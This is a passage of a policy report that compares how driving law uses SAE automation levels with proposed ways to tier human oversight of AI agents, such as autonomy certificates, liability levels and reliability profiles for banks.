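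On the same page, NHTSA discloses that companies have misreported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. It is working with them to correct the records but doesn't give the number of errors. The errors matter for a scheme in which companies classify their own systems, because these companies know their products and still made mistakes at the clearest boundary in J3016.

### Two fatal crashes at Level 2

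Federal rules specific to Level 2 systems require little besides reporting. Two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, show how much those rules do not cover.

In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a highway in San Antonio and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Ford hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. In both crashes, the Ford recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, found that both Ford drivers had relied too heavily on the automation. NTSB (2026) also criticized the car's driver monitoring, Ford's design and the lack of federal standards for Level 2.

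The Philadelphia car was going about 72 miles per hour through a work zone with a limit of 45. For the last five seconds, its monitoring system classified the driver as attentive, with high confidence, because the driver's eyes seemed to point at the road. The one photograph it saved shows the driver holding up a dark object, according to NTSB's full report. The system couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

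No federal standard required BlueCruise to perform better. Ford also let drivers using the system turn off automatic emergency braking and set the cruise control up to 20 miles per hour above the speed limit. American rules leave the driver to watch the road but don't require the car to check that the driver is watching.

Even the reporting duty worked badly. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. It learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't designed those programs to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants the duty to cover any crash that a company has the technical means to detect. Under the present wording, a company that builds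 better crash detection has to file more reports.

NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash, and that the Department of Transportation set guidelines on driver monitoring and maximum speeds. NHTSA had not responded by late June 2026.

### Tesla's Level 2 classification

Tesla sells two driver-assistance products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and classes both as Level 2. Full Self-Driving can drive through a city, stop at lights and make turns, but the driver must supervise it the whole time.

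California requires a permit to test vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 on public roads. When Tesla began giving customers an early version of its city-driving feature in 2020, it told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the feature was Level 2, because it couldn't respond to everything it might meet on the road and needed a driver's constant attention. Tesla therefore didn't need a permit for customers to try it on public streets. Companies that tested Level 4 prototypes with trained safety drivers did need a permit, and had to report how often the drivers took over.

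Whether Tesla chose the right level depends on whether Full Self-Driving is a finished product or a prototype. NHTSA's order follows J3016 on prototypes, so a system intended to become an automated driving system already counts as one. Tesla has said for years that it wants these cars to drive themselves. If that is the intent behind the feature, it is a Level 4 prototype with customers as its safety drivers. Tesla answers that it sells a supervised feature, tells drivers to supervise it, and may sell something else later. The definitions support either reading, because a company can intend this year's software to be supervised and a later version to drive itself.

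A system's level matters only for tow-aways and minor crashes under the federal order, but in California it decided whether a company needed the state's permission. A regulator who uses the same levels to assign both light and heavy duties should expect companies to fight much harder over the heavy ones.

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road, but Tesla has still faced a recall and been held partly liable for a crash. NHTSA investigated Autopilot, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. It said drivers expected more of the system than it could do, and suggested that the name "Autopilot" might contribute. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami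 found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had bent down to pick up a phone. Tesla's share, including punitive damages, came to about $243 million.

In 2022 California's DMV also accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with a claim that the system was designed for trips needing no action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla replied that it had always told drivers to stay attentive. An administrative judge sided with the DMV and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. By then Tesla had added "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced product. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California,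 and it imposed no suspension.

For years Tesla described the same technology to the state as Level 2 and to customers as self-driving, and neither description broke the rules that set the level. Bringing the descriptions closer together took a separate law on advertising and more than three years.

Crashes have continued. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report on new federal filings and how little the public can learn from them. Under NHTSA's order, companies can ask to withhold the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the account of what happened. Outsiders would most need these details to judge whether a system was doing more or less than its level implies.

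### Federal bills and proposals

Congress may write the levels into statute. The U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would direct NHTSA to make safety rules for automated driving systems and would let developers remove the steering wheel and pedals. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the bill defines those systems as Levels 3, 4 and 5 and would be the first federal statute to incorporate SAE's levels. Brooks (2026), testifying in the House for safety advocates, objected to making J3016 the de facto federal classification and argued that the bill would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already does for Level 3 and above. The bill was still pending in late June 2026, as was the U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which would direct NHTSA to help consumers understand automation.

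Some of the newer proposals depend on whether a vehicle has manual controls, rather than on its automation level alone. Inside Global Tech (2026) describes four changes to safety standards that NHTSA proposed between March and June 2026 for automated vehicles without manual controls. They cover features such as windshield wipers, gear displays and brake pedals. A Level 4 car with a steering wheel would still need wipers that clear a driver's view, but a Level 4 pod without one would not. The level alone couldn't distinguish the two vehicles, but it is easy to see whether a vehicle has a steering wheel.

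The BUILD America 250 Act, a House bill on road funding, would require a person on board an automated school bus or an automated truck carrying hazardous materials, even if the system could drive without one. This duty depends on what the vehicle carries, while a truck's automation level would be the same whether it carried gasoline or furniture. Inside Global Tech reports that the industry largely supports the bill, which suggests that companies can accept duties based on use when the reason is clear.

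NHTSA has also begun work on regulating how well automated vehicles drive. In June 2026 it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight program from the previous administration, after companies indicated few would join and safety groups complained that a voluntary program wouldn't achieve enough. By July, the current administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Those requirements would need tests of specific skills, such as yielding to an ambulance, which a vehicle's automation level doesn't measure.

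### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a test of whether a vehicle can travel "autonomously" rather than the six levels. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody monitors it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. To pass the self-driving test, a vehicle must be designed to do this with a particular feature and be able to do it safely and legally. The government judges this for the places and circumstances where the feature will operate.

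The test therefore considers both what the manufacturer intended and how well the feature performs, so an unreliable Level 4 feature isn't self-driving under the Act. The government must also issue safety principles intended to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

If a vehicle passes, the government can authorize its feature in one of two forms. A "user-in-charge" feature requires someone in the vehicle who could take control. While the feature is driving, that person can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, including for speeding, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If the vehicle signals them to take over, it must give them time to respond and deal safely with the situation if they don't. Once that time is up, they are legally responsible as a driver again.

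A "no-user-in-charge" feature doesn't need anyone on board who could drive, but a licensed operator must oversee the journey. In both forms, a company called the authorized self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorization. Under a 2018 law, anyone the vehicle injures can claim from its insurer first, without proving which company's software failed.

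These two roles don't correspond to the levels. A car with a Level 4 feature for highways, which somebody has to drive after the exit, would probably need a user-in-charge, while a Level 4 taxi would not. British law separates them because the first has a person who can take back some of the duties.

The Act also settles the disagreement between Koopman and SAE over what a Level 3 user has to notice. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that designed the scheme, concluded that a person who doesn't have to monitor the road shouldn't have to notice problems without a clear request from the vehicle. A feature that relied on its user to notice a broken suspension part would have trouble qualifying as self-driving.

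The Act restricts advertising for vehicles below the self-driving threshold. The government can reserve certain terms for authorized vehicles, and a company commits an offense if its marketing is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. California brought a similar charge against Tesla, but British regulators won't have to adapt a general law on misleading advertising to do so.

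Nobody can yet say how well the scheme works. The government has planned full implementation for the second half of 2027, with small driverless passenger services allowed earlier under permits. Under the self-driving test, officials will still have to make the hard decision of how much evidence proves that a vehicle is safe enough.

### International and European rules

Many countries, including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU, approve cars under regulations written through the United Nations. One of these regulations covers Level 2 systems, and another covers Level 3 systems.

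| | UN Regulation 157 | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Automated lane keeping, in practice Level 3 | Driver control assistance, in practice Level 2 |
| In force since | January 2021 | September 2024 |
| Who watches the road | The system | The driver |
| What the car checks | That the driver is available to take over | That the driver is paying attention |
| If the driver doesn't respond | The car stops itself safely | The car escalates its warnings, then stops |

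Regulation 157 originally allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 kilometers per hour, on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. An amendment raised the limit to 130 kilometers per hour from January 2023. The regulation also requires cars to record when the system was on and when it signaled the driver to take over, so that investigators can establish whether the system or the driver was in control.

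Regulation 171 sets requirements for Level 2 systems that American rules lack. Before a manufacturer can sell such a system, an approval authority has to examine how the system keeps the driver engaged. The manufacturer also may not describe the system in ways that overstate what it can do. Under these rules, someone other than the manufacturer would have checked BlueCruise's driver monitoring before it was sold. It is uncertain whether that would have prevented the BlueCruise crashes, because a camera can pass a test and still judge that a driver looking at a phone is watching the road.

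The regulation also requires manufacturers to tell the authority about serious incidents if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation cited this when it asked NHTSA to shorten its 30-second window to five. NHTSA's order would cover a crash in which the driver took control 12 seconds before impact, but the UN regulation would not. NHTSA kept the longer window because a handover takes time and drivers can be confused about who is in control. NHTSA seems to have the better argument, since even a ten-second handover could fall outside the shorter window.

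EU law has two categories of its own. An "automated" vehicle can drive without continuous supervision for certain periods but may still need a driver to intervene, while a "fully automated" vehicle needs no supervision. A 2022 regulation allows fully automated vehicles to be approved for three uses: carrying passengers or goods in a predefined area, traveling on a fixed route between hubs, and parking. The manufacturer has to show that the system handles the conditions of the intended use, so a campus shuttle and a city taxi need different evidence, although both are Level 4. The EU also capped each type at 1,500 vehicles a year, which limited the harm from approving a bad design but gave companies little reason to build for the European market.

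In June 2026, the UN body approved a global regulation for automated driving systems, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain. The regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA issues its own rule.

### Germany and China

Germany changed its road traffic law in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away from the road while a "highly or fully automated" function is driving. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the system prompts them to, or if it's obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. The second condition leaves some of the ambiguity that Britain tried to remove, because a driver who is lawfully reading email may miss signs that would be obvious to someone watching the road.

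German law compensates victims before that question is settled. A vehicle's registered keeper is liable for the injuries it causes whether or not anyone was at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2017 law doubled the maximum payments for harm caused by an automated function.

A second law, from 2021, covers vehicles that need no driver. The federal motor authority approves the vehicle, and the state authorities approve the area where it will operate. An operator therefore can't take a shuttle approved for a hospital campus and run it downtown just because of its automation level. The keeper also has to name a "technical supervisor", a person who can shut the vehicle down remotely or approve a maneuver it proposes, but who needn't watch it continuously.

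The clear rules led to products. In December 2021, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for heavy highway traffic at up to 60 kilometers per hour, and later raised the limit to 95. But BMW's retreat from Level 3 suggests that clear rules didn't create a large market.

China has its own national standard, with six levels that closely resemble SAE's. In 2023 its ministries opened a pilot program for Levels 3 and 4, in which a manufacturer applies together with the company that will operate the cars and the city that will host them. The first two Level 3 approvals came in December 2025. The cars qualified for the program by their level, but each approval set its own limits on roads and speeds. A Changan model could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 kilometers per hour on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox model at up to 80 on certain roads in Beijing.

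Some Chinese cities had already assigned responsibility. Under a 2022 Shenzhen regulation, the driver is responsible for a crash even if the system was driving, and the owner or manager is responsible if the car has no driver. Either can seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. A person using a Level 3 system in Shenzhen therefore bears a risk that the British Act would remove. J3016 defines who is supposed to watch the road, but governments still have to decide who should pay for a crash.

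China also found that its most urgent problem was below Level 3. In March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi car struck a highway barrier, seconds after its driver-assistance system warned the driver to take over. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do or market them as autonomous driving. In September, it published draft mandatory safety requirements for Level 2.

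### Why regulators and carmakers keep the levels

The levels remain in these laws partly because the line between Levels 2 and 3 determines whether a person is supposed to be watching. Britain and Germany drew much the same line without SAE's numbers, which suggests that this line is more useful than the rest of the scale. None of the laws described here imposes duties that increase steadily from Level 0 to Level 5.

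NHTSA's reasons are mostly practical. It has used the same categories since 2021, and companies have built their reporting around them. When commenters asked it to tailor the duties to uses such as ride-hailing, it replied that this would require overhauling the system. It prefers to collect a short report from everyone and then ask for details, including the exact level and the mileage, in the cases it investigates. That is a sensible way to detect possible safety problems, but it would be a poor way to decide which vehicles to allow on the road, because NHTSA would get the details only after a crash.

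Carmakers like the levels because they choose a system's level themselves and can predict their duties from it. The Alliance's proposal to exempt Level 2 from reporting would make that category even more useful to them. It would also end reports on the systems most drivers use, just as those systems start operating on city streets. The Alliance points out that NHTSA would still have consumer complaints and other defect reports. But NHTSA says the reports it gets under its older rule don't identify which vehicles have automation, cover only crashes in which somebody alleges a defect, and arrive quarterly.

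IIHS would keep the levels and use them more precisely. NHTSA's form groups Levels 3 to 5 in one category, and of the 1,493 crashes in Wiacek's analysis, the only ones labeled Level 3 involved four prototypes. The total includes 37 crashes of heavy vehicles and 15 of shuttles. Even with perfect mileage data, a crash rate for the whole category would mainly describe robotaxis, and a regulator could learn very little from it about a truck on a highway or a driver reading email in a traffic jam.

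## Ways to tier the oversight of AI agents

The line between Levels 2 and 3 is useful in driving law because every car does the same job, and either a person or the system has to watch the road. AI agents do many different jobs, so a regulator has to decide which facts about an agent matter, how to turn those facts into a decision, and what the company must then do. The main proposals differ on all three points.

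### The case for one scale

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party such as the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit evaluator METR or a private company would issue the certificate.

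To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, though the certifier could renew it quickly after a minor update.

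Certificates would help evaluators choose what to test. They might focus on long-term planning at levels 4 and 5, and on how the agent decides when to ask for feedback at levels 2 and 3. Developers could also use certificates when combining agents from different companies. In a system of only level 1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit them. A single number for autonomy can give evaluators and developers the shared vocabulary they need for these uses.

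The certified level is a much weaker guide to how much oversight an agent needs, since an agent that pays suppliers and one that tidies a photo library could hold the same certificate. Certifiers would also need a different test from the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose, which measures the least help an agent needs to succeed. A certificate is a guarantee that the agent will involve its user at least as much as its level requires, so a certifier would have to look for cases in which the agent should have asked the user and didn't.

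The case for a single scale is stronger in liability law, where a court wants to know who was in control when the harm happened. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels for this purpose. The idea comes from Britain's law on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to a company when the car drives itself. Users would generally be liable for agents at levels 1 to 3, and developers would bear more of the liability at levels 4 and 5. "Developers" includes everyone upstream, from the maker of the model to the company that connected it to tools, so an injured person wouldn't have to work out which of them made the mistake.

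Most such cases turn on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The levels would help a court decide how much care to expect, since users can do little about actions they cannot stop. At level 5, lawmakers might consider strict liability, under which someone pays for the harm even if they took reasonable care. Soder and colleagues hope the prospect of heavier liability would lead developers to build agents with clear control points, such as approval for payments.

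They prefer autonomy to measures of capability, such as the computing power used to train a model, because those measures don't reflect how much control the user keeps. They also prefer it to rules based on use, which suit a system with one job but not an agent that could both screen job applicants and book flights.

The scale leaves liability for a level 3 agent unclear, because responsibility starts to shift at levels 3 and 4 in the brief's summary but stays with the user at level 3 in its main text. The levels also combine control with the breadth of an agent's tasks and its access to outside tools. If a user can't interrupt an agent that does one narrow task, the agent would be low on breadth but high on loss of control, and the scale has no rule for which matters more.

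Soder and colleagues warn that if less control always meant less liability, people would deploy level 5 agents carelessly. They would therefore keep some liability on both users and developers. But a developer could also add an approval button to every step, which would lower the agent's level and shift liability to a user who clicks without reading.

### ExxonMobil's permitted levels

In most schemes, an agent's autonomy determines its duties. Zheng and colleagues' framework for ExxonMobil instead determines how much autonomy an agent is allowed. The permitted level can't exceed the agent's capability level and may have to be lower because of risk.

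| Level | What the agent can do | What the company may permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns | Do a single task when a person calls on it |
| 2 | Reason and advise | Give advice that a person acts on |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a set task | Carry out a workflow under supervision |
| 4 | Work out how to reach an open-ended goal | Pursue a goal within limits, with nobody supervising each step |
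| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt | Make decisions under policies set in advance |

One of the two deployed systems that Zheng and colleagues describe finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of level 4, but the company runs it at level 3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. Level 3 is acceptable because people can check the results against known data and reverse the repairs.

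The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It can operate at level 3, but the company only lets it advise. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well, and checking the advice often takes an engineer's judgment. Reversibility therefore directly affects both decisions, but a scale based only on the user's role would leave it out.

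The cap based on capability is harder to defend, because a narrow, well-tested system can be safe to run unsupervised even if it can't plan. A model that spots card fraud mostly recognizes patterns, so it would probably count as level 1 and could run only when a person called on it. Yet *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, the draft framework for banks that adapts the driving levels, uses real-time card-fraud decisions as its example of the highest autonomy tier. These systems accept or decline payments in milliseconds, within preset rules.

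The framework also depends on the question "Is the risk acceptable?", which Zheng and colleagues leave to whatever risk assessment a company already uses. A regulator who adopted the framework would therefore still have to choose properties and cut-offs. The two examples show that reviewers can apply the framework, but not that different reviewers would reach the same level, which Zheng and colleagues plan to study.

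There is a good case for keeping oversight levels few and simple. Lawyers and risk managers assess agents alongside engineers, and they may misapply or ignore a complicated scheme. Levels tied to particular models or benchmarks would also go out of date quickly.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a record for each deployment, called a Profile, that lists the agent's autonomy tier, domain, permitted and prohibited actions, and controls. The Profile's assurance of reliability applies only within those bounds. The draft comes from a group that includes members of MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks.

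In one example, a coding agent works on a bank's internal software. It may read code, run tests and propose changes, but it may not merge or deploy them. The Profile is valid for a month, or until the model, tools or controls change significantly. Because the Profile lists what the agent may not do, an inspector has specific limits to check. If the agent's login would let it deploy software, the Profile is wrong, even if the bank's policy forbids deployment.

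The draft rejects a composite score and keeps test results separate. The bank sets minimum results in advance, and an agent that fails a safety minimum can't get a Profile, however well it performs on average.

A Profile does have one summary number, but it grades the evidence and not the agent. Evidence is at level 1 if the bank only asserts something, level 2 if the bank has tested it, and level 3 if an independent assessor has run the tests. With one level each for the autonomy tier ($L_T$), domain ($L_O$), actions ($L_A$) and controls ($L_C$), the overall level is

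$$L = \min\{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C\}$$

A bank that had independent tests of everything except the controls, and only its own assurance about those, would get level 1. Taking the minimum is easier to justify here than in a risk score, because "independently tested" means much the same thing for controls as for actions.

The draft's most useful idea is to tier a deployment by how people actually review the agent's actions. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard. A bank might configure an agent for T2, but if the approval log is evidence that people accept everything by reflex, the deployment is T3 under the draft. Under J3016, by contrast, an inattentive person still counts as the driver.

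The log can show how long people take on each approval and how often they edit or reject a proposal. These measures are hard to interpret when the agent makes few mistakes. If the payments assistant proposed one wrong payment in every 1,000, a perfect reviewer would reject about one in 1,000, and their record would look almost the same as that of someone who approved everything.

The draft therefore also suggests planting incorrect proposals, which software blocks before they can do harm. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would stop about 18 of 20 planted ones, and one who catches 20 percent would stop about 4. The draft leaves open which results should move a deployment from T2 to T3, and whether people handle real errors differently from planted ones. It also calls for safeguards against using the tests to punish staff.

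The draft also compares two systems much like the research agent and the payments assistant. Based on actions alone, it rates a fully autonomous agent that can only read as less risky than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval. Ranking them by autonomy would reverse the order. The draft adds that sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier, and its list of actions leaves out the risk of data theft through security flaws.

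Even this comparison depends on careful scoring. The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo, with drafting for a person near the safe end and moving funds near the dangerous end. Under a literal reading of these classes, an assistant that prepares a transfer is only drafting. An assessor would have to consider what happens after the person clicks to see why the draft treats the assistant as dangerous.

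### Decision trees and movable thresholds

A regulator could also skip the scoring and decide in advance what should happen for each combination of facts. CERT/CC, the software security center at Carnegie Mellon, designed a method of this kind called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), for deciding how urgently to fix software flaws. In the version that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses, an analyst answers four questions:

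- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Could they automate the attack?
- Would it give them partial or total control of the software?
- How badly would it affect the organization's mission and the public?

A decision tree maps the answers to one of four outcomes, from routine tracking to immediate action. The questions have three, two, two and three possible answers, which makes 36 combinations, and people chose the outcome for each one. They didn't have to treat the steps between answers as equal. They could let an answer matter more in some combinations than in others, which isn't possible with an average.

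Decision trees grow quickly, though. Four properties scored from 1 to 5 would need 625 branches, while four yes-or-no questions would need only 16. SSVC also still ranks every software flaw on one scale of urgency. That suits a team deciding how soon to fix a flaw, but people who oversee agents have several different decisions to make, so a tree for agents would need to end in different kinds of duties, not just more or less urgent ones.

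In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) propose keeping categories but basing them on three dimensions that overseers track over time, an approach they call "dimensional governance". The dimensions are decision authority (who makes the decisions), process autonomy (how far the system runs without people), and accountability (who answers for the results). In their example, a financial algorithm runs with little human involvement and flags possible fraud for a person to review. If the bank let the algorithm decline transactions by itself, the algorithm would have more decision authority and need stronger safeguards, even though its process autonomy was already high.

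Crossing a threshold on one dimension changes the kind of oversight needed. When a system produces more output than people can check, they should audit samples. When it moves from giving advice to making decisions, people need stronger powers to override it. A hospital could track how often doctors override a diagnostic tool. If they almost never do, the tool may be making the decisions in practice.

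Engin and Hand compare their approach to body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight and divide into categories such as overweight. The comparison partly weakens their case, because body mass index is a single number with cut-offs. Authority and accountability also lack the standard units that height and weight have, and Engin and Hand accept that measuring the dimensions is an unsolved problem. They also say regulators should adjust the categories only for substantial changes, because adjusting them too often would create uncertainty.

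| Design | What goes in | Rule | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | Evidence of how the agent involves its user | A third party confirms a maximum level | A certificate that guides testing |
| Liability levels | Control, breadth of tasks and outside access | Less user control means less user liability | A starting point for deciding who pays |
| ExxonMobil framework | Capability and risk | Capability sets a cap, and risk can lower it | A permitted level of autonomy |
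| Agent Reliability Profile | Autonomy, domain, actions and controls | The agent must meet every minimum | A limited claim with graded evidence |
| SSVC | Answers to four questions about a software flaw | A decision tree | How urgently to act |
| Dimensional governance | Authority, autonomy and accountability | A threshold on each dimension | A change in the kind of oversight |

Only some of these designs impose duties. A certificate or a Profile gives a regulator information, and someone still has to decide which duties, if any, should follow from it.

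### What authorities do now

The EU, Singapore, Britain and the United States have not made a single autonomy level the basis of their approaches to agents.

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by use. Hiring and law enforcement, for example, are high-risk uses, which carry duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight. Under the Act, oversight of a high-risk system should match its risks, level of autonomy and context, but the Act has no scale for measuring autonomy. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk even if a person checked every ranking. The payments assistant probably wouldn't be, because paying bills isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

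In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator, working with industry, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes it as using software to check an agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds before each action, and to keep a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. Because the checks apply to actions, the same agent could be allowed to read an account but blocked from making a payment, and nobody would have to classify the whole agent as low or high risk.

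Britain is starting from existing law. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement from the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, explains how current rules apply to personal AI agents. Those rules already divide duties by the kind of harm. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming platform, which could concern all four regulators. The drawback is that the regulators might enforce their rules in different orders or expect different things of the same company.

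In November 2026, the regulators also sent ministers a letter setting out what they expect of companies that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). The financial regulator, the FCA, published its own expectations the same month in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions at speed and scale, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Companies have to identify which of these activities need authorization. An agent may therefore come under financial regulation when it gains a new function, even if its user approves as many of its actions as before.

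According to the law firm Wiggin, businesses have also asked British regulators to consider what a system does as well as how autonomous it is, and to set duties that fit its risks. The businesses don't want rules that simply divide tools into "agentic" and "non-agentic".

In April 2026, American banking agencies issued guidance on managing model risk, SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI and directs banks to rely on their broader risk management instead. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* acknowledges that this gives banks more flexibility but argues that it leaves them without clear expectations, and it offers Profiles as a partial remedy. Its lead author, Mike Hsu, knows bank supervision well because he used to run one of those agencies, but he also has an interest in the proposal's success because he now works with MLCommons, the nonprofit behind it.

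### Different duties for different agents

A regulator could attach each duty to the properties that make it useful. Suppose every agent has to keep a log of its actions, and two further duties apply when both of the relevant scores are 4 or more:

- High action authority and high irreversibility require a person's approval for each action that is hard to undo, and checks that the approvals work.
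- High independence and long unchecked work require monitoring and a means of stopping the agent.

| Agent | Authority, irreversibility | Independence, unchecked work | Further duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments assistant | 5, 5 | 2, 1 | Approval and checks on its quality |
| Research agent | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | Monitoring and a means of stopping |
| Coding agent | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | None |
| Drafting assistant | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | None |

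The payments assistant finishes a payment in moments, so an off switch would usually be too late to stop it. Its owner has to show the approver the amount and the recipient, study how people use the approval button, and plant some errors to see whether approvers catch them. The research agent takes no actions that need this kind of approval. It might spend hours following a bad source or running up costs, so its owner has to watch for that, limit the length of each session, and test the off switch.

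Neither agent is in a higher tier than the other, so the regulator doesn't have to decide how much unchecked work is as bad as an irreversible payment. The weighted ranking was so fragile because it depended on that trade-off.

The result is also fairly stable. The payments assistant and the research agent keep the same duties at any threshold from 2 to 5, though the coding agent would need monitoring at a threshold of 3. Much of this stability comes from the extreme scores in the example, and real agents with scores near the threshold would still cause disputes. But adding another agent to the market or relabelling the scores can't change anybody's duties, as long as the description that earns a 4 stays the same.

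Requiring both scores to be high lets a lower score on one scale offset a high score on the other. An agent with 5 for authority and 3 for irreversibility would be exempt from the approval duty. That may be reasonable for mistaken payments if a 3 means the bank can usually get the money back. It would be a bad rule for leaked data, because an agent can disclose a medical record without much authority to act. The regulator would need a separate duty for data, with its own trigger.

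The approval duty also has to require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. If it only required checking approvals, it would miss an agent that made payments all night with nobody approving them. That agent would score high on all four properties but have no approvals to check. A regulator could accept strict technical limits instead, such as a small cap on payments, but would have to say so.

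Suppose the log records the payments assistant's user approving everything within a second. An assessor might raise the assistant's independence score from 2 to 4. With equal weights, its index would rise from 3.25 to 3.75, which might or might not move it into a higher tier. Under the duty-by-property rule, the duty stays the same, but the assistant's owner is now failing to meet it and knows what to fix.

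A company might try to avoid the approval duty by splitting the payments assistant into one agent that prepares payments and another that sends them, so the regulator would have to score the combined system. Zheng and colleagues do this for the drilling data system, whose parts each reach level 3 alone but level 4 together.

### What separate duties cost

Separate duties make the rules more complicated. Two triggers produce four possible sets of duties, but six would produce 64, and each trigger needs its own definition and threshold. A small company could find it harder to work out its obligations than to look up the duties for one tier. Zheng and colleagues' concern about schemes that people misapply or ignore applies here too. A regulator could limit the problem by starting with a few duties and adding another only when it can name a harm that the existing ones miss.

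Agents also become harder to compare. An inspector with time to visit only one company this month couldn't use the rule to choose between the payments assistant and the research agent. The inspector could rank agents separately for each duty, for example by the value of the payments they make or the length of their unsupervised sessions. Those rankings would help a payments specialist choose between two payment agents, but they wouldn't help the head of the agency divide staff between payments and monitoring. Somebody would have to make that choice openly, using evidence about harm that an autonomy score doesn't contain.

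Gathering the evidence may take the most work. Assessors would need permission lists, approval logs and records of how long agents run, and agents change often. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* reports that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on a platform with more than 125 live AI uses. If each use needed one Profile, and each Profile lasted a month, as the coding agent's does, the bank would have to renew at least 1,500 a year.

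The draft proposes testing a shared platform once and letting the agents built on it inherit its controls. Software could then fill in most of the simplest Profiles automatically. This saves work but concentrates the risk, because one false claim about the platform would invalidate the Profile of every agent that relied on it. The draft proposes trials to measure these burdens, and calls for reconsidering the approach if Profiles prove too burdensome or don't help anyone make decisions.

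A single scale still requires some of this work. Feng and colleagues would also require private tests, an evidence-based case and a renewal when the tools or environment change. A company can quickly assign its own agent an autonomy level, but an inspector would still have to read the logs to check whether people really approve the agent's actions.
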